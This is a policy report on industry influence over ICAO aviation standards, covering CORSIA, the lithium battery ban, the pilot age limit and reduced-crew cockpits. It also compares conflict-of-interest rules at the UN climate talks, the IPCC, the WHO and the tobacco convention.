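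Commercial secrecy is a good reason to protect an engine maker's test data, but a much weaker one for withholding a trade association's opinion on a baseline, especially since IATA published its own. The broadcasts also come late in the process. In 2022 the Assembly changed one paragraph of the Council's draft on CORSIA, to ask for a methodology and timetable for future reviews. InfluenceMap found that CAEP's report on its February 2025 meeting appeared only 11 days before the Assembly opened. At the February meeting, CAEP's members did propose a group to discuss governance.

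CAEP's secrecy makes industry influence even harder to judge in a second case, the first global carbon dioxide standard for aeroplanes. ICAO adopted it in March 2017, and it applies to new designs from 2020. Manufacturers know best how much fuel their future aircraft will burn and what it would cost to burn less, so regulators need their data to set a limit that is demanding but achievable. The same data would help a company argue for a limit that its planned aircraft already meet. The manufacturers left no public record of requests comparable to IATA's on CORSIA, so the standard can't be compared with what they asked for and is not good evidence for or against capture.

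### Did governments want a weak scheme anyway?

InfluenceMap argues that the airlines proposed CORSIA, helped develop it and then weakened it. The main rival explanation is that many governments wanted a weak scheme for their own reasons, and the airlines happened to agree.

The evidence on participation favours this rival explanation. IATA wanted a mandatory scheme, partly because airlines dislike competitors escaping the cost. Governments made it voluntary until 2027, and several large countries stayed out. China, India and Russia also had objections that went well beyond the airlines' requests. China, for example, considered CORSIA's goal inconsistent with the principles of international climate law. These governments would probably have opposed strict common rules even without IATA's lobbying.

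The choice of offsetting is harder to explain without the airlines' influence. The EU already had an emissions trading system, IATA publicly promoted a different approach, and the Assembly told the Council to consider the industry's proposal. Governments outside Europe disliked the EU's system too, so they might have settled on offsetting anyway. But IATA gave them a developed alternative that airlines had already promised to support, which must have made agreement easier.

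The 2020 change fits both explanations. IATA asked first and ICAO acted six weeks later, but the EU, which had pushed for a stronger scheme in 2016, also supported the change. In 2022 the airlines and 59 governments asked for the same baseline and did not get it. This is evidence against the claim that ICAO simply adopts whatever the airlines want, although the compromise left them better off than under the original formula.

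The two explanations also overlap, because several of the governments that wanted the looser baseline own large airlines. When the United Arab Emirates or Ethiopia asks ICAO to limit costs, it may be defending national development, airline profits or both.

The airlines' influence also has to be judged against what would have happened without their support. If ICAO would otherwise have adopted a strict global scheme, the airlines did a lot of damage. If it would have adopted nothing, they helped to produce a weak scheme that at least made airlines in many countries measure and report their emissions. Resistance from China, India and Russia makes the strict scheme the less likely of the two. A third possibility is that the EU would have revived its system for long-haul flights, leaving other governments to decide whether to retaliate or copy it. That might have been considerably stricter than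 CORSIA on some of the world's busiest routes, and avoiding it was one of the airlines' main reasons for supporting a global scheme.

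## Do pilots' and controllers' unions balance industry in ICAO?

Unions balance industry in ICAO on some questions, mainly those that affect pilots and controllers at work. The unions know the work, have permanent seats and sometimes oppose the airlines. But they have little money, want to protect their members' jobs and pay, and often agree with the industry.

### Who the unions are and where they sit

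Three federations do most of this work:

- IFALPA represents airline pilots through their national associations.
- IFATCA does the same for air traffic controllers, and says it speaks for tens of thousands of them.
- The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) represents transport unions more generally, including those of cabin crew and ground staff.

The pilots' federation (IFALPA), the controllers' federation (IFATCA) and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) all depend mainly on subscriptions from their member associations. Unlike the other two, the ITF is not one of the Air Navigation Commission's eight regular observers, so it has to rely more on large meetings such as the Assembly. In 2025 the three federations presented a paper there on peer support for aviation workers with mental health problems, according to Jordaan's *Outcomes of the 42nd ICAO Assembly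 (AVMED)*.

IFATCA lists the ANC panels where it does and does not have a member:

- It has members on the panels for surveillance, communications, meteorology, flight operations, safety management, separation and airspace safety, air traffic management operations, air traffic management requirements and performance, aerodrome design, remotely piloted aircraft, instrument flight procedures, and training and licensing.
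- It has none on the panels for airworthiness, dangerous goods, accident investigation, navigation systems, information management and frequency spectrum.

Controllers have no special knowledge of how to certify an aircraft or pack a battery, so these gaps are sensible. But they also mean IFATCA's twelve panels give it little influence over manufacturers.

Even this presence stretches IFATCA's budget. In its 2025 liaison report, IFATCA said it could pay its panel members' expenses only because work and family commitments kept some of them from travelling. The liaison officer wrote that his job would be impossible without the support of his employer, Airservices Australia, which has agreed to support him for three years. Airservices runs Australia's air traffic control, so it is the kind of organisation that CANSO represents. Nothing suggests that Airservices tells him what to say, but IFATCA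 would have a problem if Airservices withdrew its support.

The unions also work closely with trade associations. IFATCA listed nine papers that it had co-presented or endorsed at ICAO's 2024 Air Navigation Conference. All nine also carried the name of at least one business association, and seven carried IATA's. Most were on subjects such as runway safety and interference with satellite navigation, where controllers and airlines want much the same thing. A union's seat at ICAO is therefore weak evidence that it opposes industry there.

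### Lithium batteries on passenger aircraft

A damaged or badly made lithium-ion battery can overheat and catch fire. Airliners carry halon gas to suppress fires in the cargo hold, but FAA tests showed that halon puts out the flames without stopping the overheating. The batteries keep releasing explosive gases, and an explosion can knock panels off the walls of the hold and let the halon escape. Claims Journal's *UN Panel Rejects Rechargable Battery Ban on Air Shipments Despite Fire Risk* (2015), an Associated Press report, describes these tests and the vote that followed.

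According to ICAO, the manufacturers' association ICCAIA worked with the pilots' federation IFALPA on a paper for ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel in April 2015. By October, the industry had split.

| Group | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Battery makers | No ban, and no limit yet on how much charge a battery could hold |
| Airlines (IATA) | No ban, but a charge of no more than 30% |
| Aircraft manufacturers (ICCAIA) | No densely packed batteries on passenger aircraft until safer methods existed |
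| Pilots (IFALPA and its American member, ALPA) | A ban on passenger aircraft until adequate rules existed, and protection for cargo aircraft |

The panel rejected a ban by 11 votes to 7. The members from ten countries and IATA voted against it. The members from the United States, Russia, Brazil, China and Spain voted for it, as did the pilots' and manufacturers' members. The countries alone would have rejected it by ten to five, so the outside organisations' votes did not decide the result.

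IATA's cargo chief told The Loadstar that most incidents involved counterfeit, badly packed or undeclared batteries, so a ban would stop only honest shippers. ICAO gave a similar reason for the majority's view and also cited the need to ship small quantities. A shipment that began smoking at Heathrow that August fits this argument, since its test report was counterfeit and its air waybill was wrong. But the 30% charge limit that IATA preferred had the same weakness, because airlines could not check the charge and a shipper who forges a test report can also lie about the charge.

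Supporters of the ban replied that airlines could not judge the risk without knowing how many batteries were on board. Nearly 30 airlines had already stopped accepting bulk shipments, so IATA's own industry was divided.

The ANC then recommended the ban against the panel's advice. The battery makers' association called this an "unprecedented departure" from ICAO's procedures, Flight Safety Foundation reported. On 22 February 2016 ICAO announced that the Council had adopted an interim ban, effective 1 April, according to AIN's *ICAO Bans Lithium-ion Battery Shipments by Passenger Airlines* (2016). The decision came less than four months after the panel's vote, compared with the usual two years or so.

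The pilots did not get everything they wanted, because the ban left out cargo airlines, whose crews face the same kind of fire. The pilots also had powerful allies in Boeing, Airbus and the FAA, which had supplied the most important evidence. It is hard to say whether they would have won without these allies. Boeing and Airbus had a commercial reason to support the pilots, since a cargo fire that destroyed an airliner would damage their reputation. Airlines and battery makers, by contrast, earned money from the shipments.

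The public knows how the members voted only because somebody leaked the secret ballot. IATA's cargo chief objected to the leak, saying people might feel obliged to vote a certain way if others could see their votes. He may be right about some members, but without the leak, an outsider could easily have assumed that aviation companies had all voted together.

### The pilot age limit

ICAO's Annex 1, on licensing, bars pilots from international commercial flights once they turn 65, or 60 if they fly alone. IATA's *Upper Age Limit for Pilots* raised the subject at the 2022 Assembly. In 2024, IATA and five governments co-sponsored Canada's *Levering Technology and Oversight Activities to Assess Pilot Age Limit*.

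At the 2025 Assembly, IATA proposed raising the age limit for pilots on multi-pilot flights to 67. According to FlightGlobal, IATA argued that medical studies supported the change, that the world was short of pilots, and that ICAO had successfully raised the limit from 60 to 65 in 2006.

IFALPA objected that IATA wanted to raise the pilot retirement age first and collect the safety data afterwards. IFALPA asked for "significant scientific research" and a clear safety case, according to FLYING's *What Different Nations Are Saying About Raising Pilot Retirement Age*. At least eight countries supported a higher age limit, including New Zealand, Japan and Egypt. Iran opposed it, India and China wanted more data, and Colombia worried about older pilots' reactions in crowded airspace. The United States did not comment.

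The Assembly's Technical Commission left the pilot age limit at 65, acknowledged that the medical science was inconclusive, and supported collecting more data. Both sides claimed more than this outcome justified. ALPA's *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025) described IATA's paper as "soundly rejected". *A Reflection on the Outcomes of ICAO's 42nd Assembly* (Reynaert, 2025), a blog post by an IATA executive, described the outcome as an important indication of the direction governments should take.

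ALPA was right that IATA did not get its amendment. But according to Jordaan, the commission also backed strengthening the medical system "to support a global increase in age limit in a safe manner". That wording sounds more like preparation for a later increase than a final refusal, so IATA has some reason to keep trying.

IFALPA's objection may have made it easier for governments to refuse, but ICAO's secretariat had also told the meeting that the science was inconclusive. China and India would probably have asked for data anyway.

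### One pilot in the cockpit

Airbus and Dassault approached EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, in 2017 about flying airliners with fewer pilots, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. EASA studied both extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests, and single-pilot operations, in which one pilot flies the whole way.

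The manufacturers argue that modern automation leaves little for a second pilot to do during much of a long cruise. Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest, and the first version would reduce the number needed. This would save airlines money and help them cope with a shortage of pilots. Airbus also says pilots could balance work and rest better, according to Travel Tomorrow.

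Pilots' unions launched the "Safety Starts with Two" campaign in June 2023. ALPA's *RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) calls the judgement and coordination of two pilots "irreplaceable" and opposes any reduction in crew below two. The European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions, cited the 737 MAX as evidence that commercial pressure can distort certification, and warned of regulatory capture. The dispute had already reached ICAO at its 2022 Assembly, where similar proposals worried the German pilots' union and IFALPA, according to Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*.

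EASA commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Its *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a survey, interviews with industry and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking). The other, in an A350 simulator, tested how a lone pilot would handle failures.

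European rules let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The manufacturers' concept would extend this to 120–150 minutes. Earlier research suggested that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, could last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment did not find that it harmed the crew's performance when an emergency cut the rest short, but the crews did have trouble working as a team again. In the A350 experiment, most participants struggled to follow a rule requiring the woken pilot to wait a fixed time before helping. Several called the rule unrealistic, especially if the sleeping pilot was the captain.

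EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement was as safe as having two pilots on duty. That is weaker than finding it unsafe, and part of the uncertainty arose because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to help pilots brief each other when one took over. Without those details, the researchers could not estimate how well the systems would work. But a company that asks a regulator to relax a rule should supply the evidence, and the manufacturers have little reason to complain about a cautious result if they withheld some of it.

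EASA had moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 before it published the final report (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in normal two-pilot flights first. The unions welcomed this, but the study gave EASA its own reasons to delay, so the delay does not show that the unions' campaign worked.

Smaller airline crews are still under discussion in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation and that developers have demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. EASA expects that a "smart cockpit", which could monitor a pilot's alertness and take over some of the work, might eventually make smaller crews possible. Data from two-pilot flights could therefore become the manufacturers' best argument for removing one of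 the pilots. The manufacturers would still need ICAO's approval, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*.

### Safety or jobs?

Pilots stood to gain different things in the three disputes. The battery ban protected their lives but did little for their pay. Keeping the age limit at 65 helps younger pilots get promoted sooner but costs older ones up to two years of salary, probably at the top of the scale. Pilots disagree about the limit, and *Update on ICAO 42nd Assembly and ALPA/APA Statements* (2025), a post on a pilots' forum, came from a group that wants it raised. Smaller crews would mean fewer jobs, so the unions' safety argument also serves their members' financial interest.

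Outsiders cannot tell the unions' motives from their statements, but they can ask what evidence would change the unions' minds. IFALPA's position on age passes this test fairly well, because IFALPA asked for research and a safety case that somebody could produce. ALPA's position on crew size does worse, because if two pilots are irreplaceable, no simulator study could justify removing one. The German union rejects a single pilot in any phase of flight, though it also says it is open to technology that improves safety.

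Some of those who agreed with the unions had no reason to protect pilots' jobs. Boeing and Airbus supported the battery ban, and the Dutch-led researchers found gaps in the case for smaller crews. Their evidence should count for more than the unions' campaign, but it also means that the campaign was not just about jobs.

Sometimes a union's concern for safety can't be separated from its concern for its members' jobs. The paper on mental health argued that pilots and other workers hide problems because they fear losing their licences. Support from colleagues could help them keep their jobs and make flying safer. Governments supported the idea but were cautious about linking it to medical certification. A union's financial interest, like IATA's, is a reason to check its argument, but it does not make the argument wrong.

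### Crash victims' families and the pilots' seat at the IAEA

The Air Crash Victims' Families' Federation International has a clearer interest in safety than unions or airlines, because its members do not gain from selling tickets or from keeping two pilots in the cockpit. ICAO has scheduled a regional workshop on helping victims and their families. The federation is on ICAO's list of invited organizations, but it is not among the ANC's regular observers.

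Families can put pressure on governments after an accident and ask why a known danger went uncorrected. They would find it harder to challenge a failure probability in a draft Standard unless they could hire an engineer. They also get involved after an accident, whereas a manufacturer can influence the rule before the aircraft flies.

The pilots' union also has an observer on the IAEA's transport committee, because airliners carry radioactive material. The IAEA lists no union for port, rail or nuclear workers, who also handle this material. The observer can raise the risks to flight crews, but one person can't be expected to follow several technical groups at once, as a larger industry delegation can.

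### What makes a counterweight effective

Independent expertise is the first requirement, but it is of little use without data. Pilots know how a confusing warning feels in a cockpit, but they could not object to MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, while Boeing kept it out of their manual. In the battery dispute, the FAA's tests were publicly funded, so the pilots could use evidence that no company controlled. The crew-size study had independent researchers, but they lacked some of the manufacturers' information.

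A standing seat lets a group notice bad proposals early and learn the procedure, but it does not guarantee success. IFATCA, for example, wanted a study group on human factors and was surprised when the ANC declined to create one in 2024. A group that attends regularly but can't afford to staff the panels will also see many drafts only after others have settled the details.

A counterweight to industry therefore needs enough money to pay specialists for years, not just to cover travel, and ideally from a source that the industry cannot cut off. Union subscriptions are a fairly secure source, but IFATCA's reliance on volunteers and on one observer's employer shows that they raise far too little.

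The people who supply the information also need protection from reprisal. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) describes a survey of 7,200 pilots for the European Cockpit Association. About 24% said they had flown while tired or unfit without reporting it, 69% worried about the consequences of refusing to extend a duty period, and only 12% trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, so these figures may not hold for all European pilots. A federation can raise such problems at ICAO without naming the pilots who reported them, which is one of its main advantages over an individual expert, but it can do this only if pilots trust it enough to report them.

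## What conflict-of-interest rules do intergovernmental bodies have, and do they work?

Besides strengthening industry's opponents, an international body can restrict what industry may do. Intergovernmental bodies do this with five main kinds of rule, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of rule | Example | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | UN climate talks | Delegates state their affiliation, and observers may also state who paid for them |
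| Published submissions | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Authors can choose to publish their papers |
| Recusal | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Authors with a conflict give up the interest or step out of the discussion |
| Limits on money and staff | World Health Organization (WHO) | No company money for writing standards, and no company secondees |
| Exclusion | Tobacco control convention | Governments should keep tobacco employees off their delegations |

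The order is only rough, because a modest rule that people obey can do more than a strict one that governments ignore.

### Disclosure at the climate talks

Governments meet every year under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) at conferences called COPs. Campaigners had long complained that oil and gas lobbyists attended them as members of national delegations. In 2023 AP reported that the UN would require delegates to disclose their affiliation. The UN would also ask about their relationship with whoever nominated them, and flag anyone who declined to answer.

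The UNFCCC secretariat added two optional questions to registration for COP30, held in Brazil in 2025. According to UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process*, observers can now name who funded their attendance and declare that it aligns with the aims of the climate treaties. The published list of participants shows who declined to answer. The questions do not apply to people on national delegations, which is a large gap because a coalition of campaign groups counted at least 164 fossil-fuel lobbyists on government badges at COP30, according to The Independent's *Cop30 climate talks in Brazil see record presence of fossil fuel lobbyists*.

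The older question about affiliation does cover national delegates, but many avoid it. *Transparency concerns at COP30*, by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, found that 54% of them gave no type of affiliation or chose a vague one such as "Guest" or "Other". At COP31 in November 2026, 19% did not disclose their relationship with their delegation, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). Gulati (2026), in *COP31*, put the figure at 42% if guests of the nominating body are also counted. The 54% and 19% figures measure different things, so the lower figure is not evidence of improvement, and Transparency International saw little improvement.

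The lists have still revealed a good deal about how companies get in. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) covered 103 corporations and associations that the coalition had selected for their poor lobbying records. Down To Earth's breakdown of their delegates adds up to 501 people:

- 222 had additional national delegation badges, often called overflow badges.
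- 203 came through non-governmental organisations.
- 45 were guests of Türkiye, the host.
- 31 belonged to countries' official negotiating delegations.

About half had national badges, but only 6% came as part of an official negotiating delegation. Counting only observers would have missed those with national badges, while assuming that everyone with a national badge was negotiating would have overstated the number of negotiators.

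Screening one delegation may also leave people with industry links free to attend through others. The European Commission kept people with fossil-fuel links out of its own COP30 delegation, but Transparency International's *COP Talks* found 63 people with such links on the delegations of nine EU member states. Most worked for utilities, finance companies and infrastructure firms, not oil and gas producers, so the count depends on a fairly broad definition of a fossil-fuel link.

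Disclosure has not visibly kept lobbyists away. The coalition counted about one in 25 COP30 participants as fossil fuel lobbyists, the highest share it had recorded. But Arab News' *Fossil fuel lobbyists out in force at Amazon climate talks* pointed out that comparisons with earlier years are tricky because the UN has published fuller lists since COP28. Better disclosure can raise the number of lobbyists counted even if no more of them attend.

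### Published papers at the IMO and closed ones at CAEP

At the IMO, which sets rules for shipping, people who submit papers to the environment committee can choose to publish them, and delegates do not have to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to InfluenceMap. Position papers at the climate talks are public. CAEP, ICAO's environment committee, does not let people publish the papers they submit, and it requires delegates to sign non-disclosure agreements.

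When papers are published, outsiders can compare what was requested with the outcome. They can do this for IATA's Assembly papers on CORSIA but not for proposals made inside CAEP. A weakness of the IMO's version is that an author can keep an embarrassing paper private.

At least one CAEP member has urged more transparency, and at the February 2025 meeting members proposed an ad hoc group on governance. That September, InfluenceMap thought ICAO had yet to improve. According to the Irish Examiner, ICAO replied that it was committed to more transparency as part of a "cultural transformation" begun in 2022, and that the Assembly would review progress. Neither account includes any result from the proposed group.

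### Recusal at the IPCC

The IPCC assesses climate research for governments. Its current policy defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that could "significantly impair the individual's objectivity" or give somebody an unfair advantage (IPCC, 2024).

The IPCC's policy distinguishes bias from conflict of interest. An author who firmly believes in nuclear power may be biased, and the IPCC can deal with that by choosing co-authors who disagree. An author who owns a patent that the report could make more valuable has a conflict of interest, which remains even if the team is balanced.

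IPCC authors, review editors, elected leaders and technical support staff fill in a form about their employment, consulting, research funding, investments and patents, and about who pays for their IPCC travel. Someone with a conflict can resolve it, for example by selling the investment or staying out of the relevant discussions and decisions. If the conflict can't be resolved, the person normally cannot take part. The IPCC can make an exception for an author whose contribution is unique if it can manage the conflict, but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

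People who prepare a report should also avoid approving its text on behalf of a government. ICAO is less strict about overlapping roles. It let the controllers' nominee chair a panel while he was an observer at the commission that reviewed the panel's drafts.

The main weakness of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy is that outsiders can rarely check how the IPCC applies it. With some exceptions, disclosure forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. The policy also ignores past interests that can no longer reasonably affect behaviour, so someone who has left an oil company may have nothing to declare.

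In March 2013 a committee reviewed the conflict-of-interest forms of all 45 members of the IPCC's two elected bureaus and found no conflicts, according to IPCC (2018). Some of the committee were concerned about how little information the forms contained. The result could mean that governments had nominated suitable candidates, or that the forms were not detailed enough to reveal a problem.

### The WHO's limits on money and staff

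The WHO's member governments adopted a much broader set of rules in May 2016. Under WHO's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016):

- The organisation "does not accept secondments from private sector entities".
- It may not use company contributions for normative work, which includes writing standards, or let a programme become dependent on company money.
- Companies take no part in its decisions.
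- It does not allow commercial exhibitions at its meetings or co-sponsor meetings that companies organise.
- It does not deal with the tobacco or arms industries at all.

The WHO's framework treats trade associations as part of the private sector, along with state-owned companies that act like private ones. The WHO can also put a charity or university in this category if companies have enough influence over it. ICAO, by contrast, lists IATA, the airlines' trade association, among non-governmental organisations, together with unions and scientific societies.

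Companies can still give the WHO evidence. At a hearing, for instance, they present their views and answer questions but do not join a debate. The WHO should invite all interested organisations on the same basis and, where possible, publish the positions they present.

The drug industry's international association, IFPMA (2016), wanted governments to review the framework periodically in case it became "a barrier, rather than a facilitator". G2H2, a network of health campaigners, made the opposite criticism that year, that the text draws no clear line beyond tobacco and arms. The framework defines conflicts of interest in general terms, but officials have to judge each case. A specialised unit assesses the risk of all but the simplest proposals. The unit that wants to work with the company then usually makes the decision, even though it has a reason to play down the risk.

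The framework also has a gap at the WHO's governing meetings. Outside organisations must declare their delegates' affiliations, but this rule does not cover company employees on national delegations.

Governments asked for an evaluation in 2019 of how the WHO had implemented the framework and how it had affected the organisation's work. The WHO still applies it, according to a WHO page on the February 2026 meeting of its Executive Board. Ten years of use is some evidence against the fear that the WHO could not work under such rules, but it doesn't show whether companies have less influence than before. Testing that would require comparing their proposals with WHO texts from before and after 2016.

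### Exclusion under the tobacco convention

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control has the strictest rules. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect tobacco policymaking from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. Governments agreed detailed guidelines in 2008, according to Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*.

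Under WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, governments should deal with the tobacco industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it. They should reject policies drafted by tobacco companies or with their help, and keep the companies' employees off official committees. They also "should not nominate any person employed by the tobacco industry" to delegations at the treaty's meetings. The same applies to state-owned tobacco companies.

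Article 5.3 is binding, but the guidelines only encourage governments to adopt these measures as far as their own law allows. Some governments have done so in detail. In Britain, DHSC's *Guidance for government engagement with the tobacco industry* (2025) applies to every official who deals with the industry or people affiliated with it, not only those in the health department.

The guidelines did not keep the industry out of the treaty's meetings. A member government asked to discuss "evolving issues" of interference, so the treaty's sixth conference received a report on them, the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Implementation of Article 5.3 of the WHO FCTC*. Two conferences later, in 2018, governments decided that they would have to declare any conflicts of interest involving the industry, as would accredited observers, journalists and members of the public. According to Corporate Accountability's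 *Safeguarding public health from Big Tobacco* (2025), they did this because the industry had infiltrated the meetings for years.

So the exclusion rule needed a disclosure rule to support it, but at the tenth conference three of the WHO's regions were still urging the others to submit their declarations. Corporate Accountability, which calls the problem "infiltration", campaigns against the industry, but governments evidently thought it serious enough to change their own rules. The evasion does not prove that the guidelines failed, since more tobacco employees might have attended without them.

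### What ICAO and the IAEA require

ICAO and the IAEA have rules of most of these kinds, but they apply them to fewer people.

| Who | ICAO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | May not take outside instructions (Article 59 of the Chicago Convention) | May not take outside instructions (Article VII of the Statute) |
| Nominated experts | Panel members act in a personal capacity, under the 2014 rules | Committee members present a national view |
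| Observers | Those at CAEP sign non-disclosure agreements | A state's comment takes precedence over theirs |
| National delegates | Nobody with a financial interest in an international airline may represent a state on the Council | Committee members need not work for a regulator |

Conflict-of-interest rules are strictest for secretariat staff, including secondees, and much looser for the people who draft and review standards. National delegates to the climate talks are at least asked about their affiliation, though many avoid a clear answer. ICAO, according to Eco-Business, does not find out whether its national delegates also work for companies.

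ICAO's rule excluding airline interests from its Council is more than 70 years older than the WHO framework, but it applies only at the end of the standard-setting process.

The rules differ most on drafting. ICAO lets trade associations nominate panel members and, since 2024, submit finished drafts. Under the tobacco guidelines, governments should refuse drafts from industry. Letting a company vote on an expert panel would also be hard to reconcile with the WHO's rule that companies take no part in decisions.

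ICAO also accepts commercial sponsors and exhibitors at some of its symposia, whereas the WHO bans commercial exhibitions at its meetings. Sponsorship probably matters less than a panel seat, because companies don't draft Standards at these events, though a sponsor may gain goodwill and time with officials. It would matter more if the money helped pay for work on rules that affect the sponsor, a risk the WHO addresses by banning company money for normative work.

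### Would strict rules drive experts away?

ICAO defends its present system on the grounds that it needs industry's expertise and confidential data. If engineers could only answer questions at a hearing, they might not be there to catch a drafting group's mistakes as they happen. The EU made a broader version of this argument in 2016, when its representative said that the WHO had to be able to engage with many different actors (Intellectual Property Watch, 2016).

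Excluding industry entirely would be a poor fit for aviation or nuclear power. The tobacco guidelines rest on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health, because the product causes disease. Airlines and the public both want to avoid crashes, so their interests conflict only on some questions, such as how much to spend to prevent a rare failure.

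A body can hear from industry without letting it draft or decide, as the WHO does through its hearings. India described the WHO framework in 2016 as neither encouraging nor discouraging engagement. A body can also protect confidential data without keeping everything secret. The WHO's system for recording its dealings with outside organisations has four levels of access, from a public register to sensitive information that only a few staff can see. ICAO could grade CAEP's papers in a similar way instead of closing them all. In the rare case where an expert with a conflict of interest cannot be replaced, making a public exception, as the IPCC does, seems better than banning the expert or staying silent about the conflict.

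Companies would also find it hard to stay away, because a manufacturer that refused to explain its aircraft to ICAO would leave the rules for that aircraft to people who understood it less well, including its competitors. The threat to withdraw is more credible from individual engineers, who may decide that taking part isn't worth the paperwork.

The more serious difficulty with barring industry from drafting standards is that someone else would have to do it, and ICAO and the IAEA are already short of money and staff. Unless governments paid for more engineers, the two bodies would probably produce fewer standards, or rely on the few countries that could spare the staff to write them.

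## Does industry participation make safety standards weaker?

Industry participation can weaken a safety standard, but it can also make the standard better informed, or stricter than the public needs. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is largest at ICAO or the IAEA. The available evidence comes from companies' incentives, research on other regulators, and the few cases where outsiders can compare a company's request with the outcome.

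### What companies contribute

Companies are usually the first to learn how their equipment fails, because their mechanics find the cracked parts and their engineers have the test results. A regulator working without the companies might require an inspection of a part that no mechanic can reach, or set a deadline that no factory can meet. Governments would then file differences instead of complying, and the Standard would do little for safety.

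Even a decision that favours industry may be reasonable. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on regulatory capture, Moss and Carpenter describe the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument about fields so complex that regulators need specialised information from companies. Companies can use that need to their advantage, but the public may still be better off than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated.

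Companies also suffer from each other's accidents. A crash can frighten the passengers of other airlines, and a reactor accident can lead governments to close plants whose owners did nothing wrong. So a careful company wants its careless competitors to follow strict rules. This interest helps explain why nuclear operators founded WANO, their peer review association, after Chernobyl.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) concluded in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power. Because they were studying voluntary initiatives, their conclusion is better evidence for letting companies share what they know than for letting them draft governments' rules.

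### What the accident record can show

Defenders of the present system can point to aviation's very good safety record. The two main accident counts for 2025 differ because they cover different flights and define an accident differently.

| | ICAO | IATA |
|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | Scheduled commercial flights | Commercial flights, including charters |
| Number of flights | 38 million | 38.7 million |
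| Accidents | 85 | 51 |
| Fatal accidents | 4 | 8 |
| Deaths | 387, including people on the ground | 394, on board only |

Annual death counts vary widely. ICAO (2025) counted 72 deaths in 2023 and 296 in 2024. One Air India crash caused 67% of the deaths in ICAO's 2025 count, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

ICAO also reported that fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but this could be luck. If accidents happened independently at an average of seven a year, about one year in six would have ten or more, and about one in six would have four or fewer.

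Accident rates are more informative over longer periods. IATA (2026) put the fatal accident rate at one per 3.5 million flights for 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021–2025, a fall of about 38%.

This improvement does not show that ICAO writes its Standards well, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all changed over the same period, and nobody can observe what would have happened if companies had stayed out of the drafting. Airlines registered in Africa had about 50 times as many accidents per flight in 2021–2025 as those registered in North Asia, although the same ICAO Standards cover both regions. Most of that gap must come from how countries apply the Standards, and from their aircraft, airports and money.

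The record also leaves out dangers that have not yet caused an accident, such as MCAS before October 2018. Even after an accident, others may not learn from it. IATA found that only 63% of investigation reports for 2019–2023 met governments' obligations under the Chicago Convention, and only 19% in Africa.

### How participation can harm the public

The companies that know most about a danger can also choose what to reveal. Boeing did not pass on a simulator result that suggested a problem with MCAS, and TEPCO took about three years to tell its regulator how high a tsunami might be. An expert committee that relied on either company would have had incomplete information, even if its other members were honest.

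Much of the harm from a failure also falls on outsiders. The Air India crash killed 19 people on the ground. A reactor accident can force people living nearby out of their homes, and climate change harms people who have never flown. If the companies that would pay for a precaution dominate the discussion, these people's losses will probably count for too little.

Companies may also want more regulation than the public needs. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. Only governments can forbid companies from entering a market, so an established industry will try to use that power to keep out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

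Stigler's main statistical evidence came from state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. He found tighter limits in states where the average rail journey was short, where trucks competed best. Limits were looser where farms had many trucks or roads were good. These three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

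The pattern fits railway influence, but the farmers evidently had influence too, and allowing heavier trucks on better roads is sensible policy. The weight limits in Texas and Louisiana are more direct evidence of railway influence. Both states allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

Stigler draws on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why the public loses. In ProMarket's (2021) summary, a compact group of producers can organise more easily than a mass of consumers. ICAO's list of invited organisations fits this explanation, as it has many business groups but no general passengers' association.

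Safety rules can also protect established companies. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman has made this point about American drug approval, whose costs large companies can bear more easily than small ones. In 1986, at the request of its new ski industry, Japan adopted a safety standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met. The official reason was that Japanese snow was different. Büthe and Mattli (2010) use this case in *Standards for global markets* to show how a standard can block imports.

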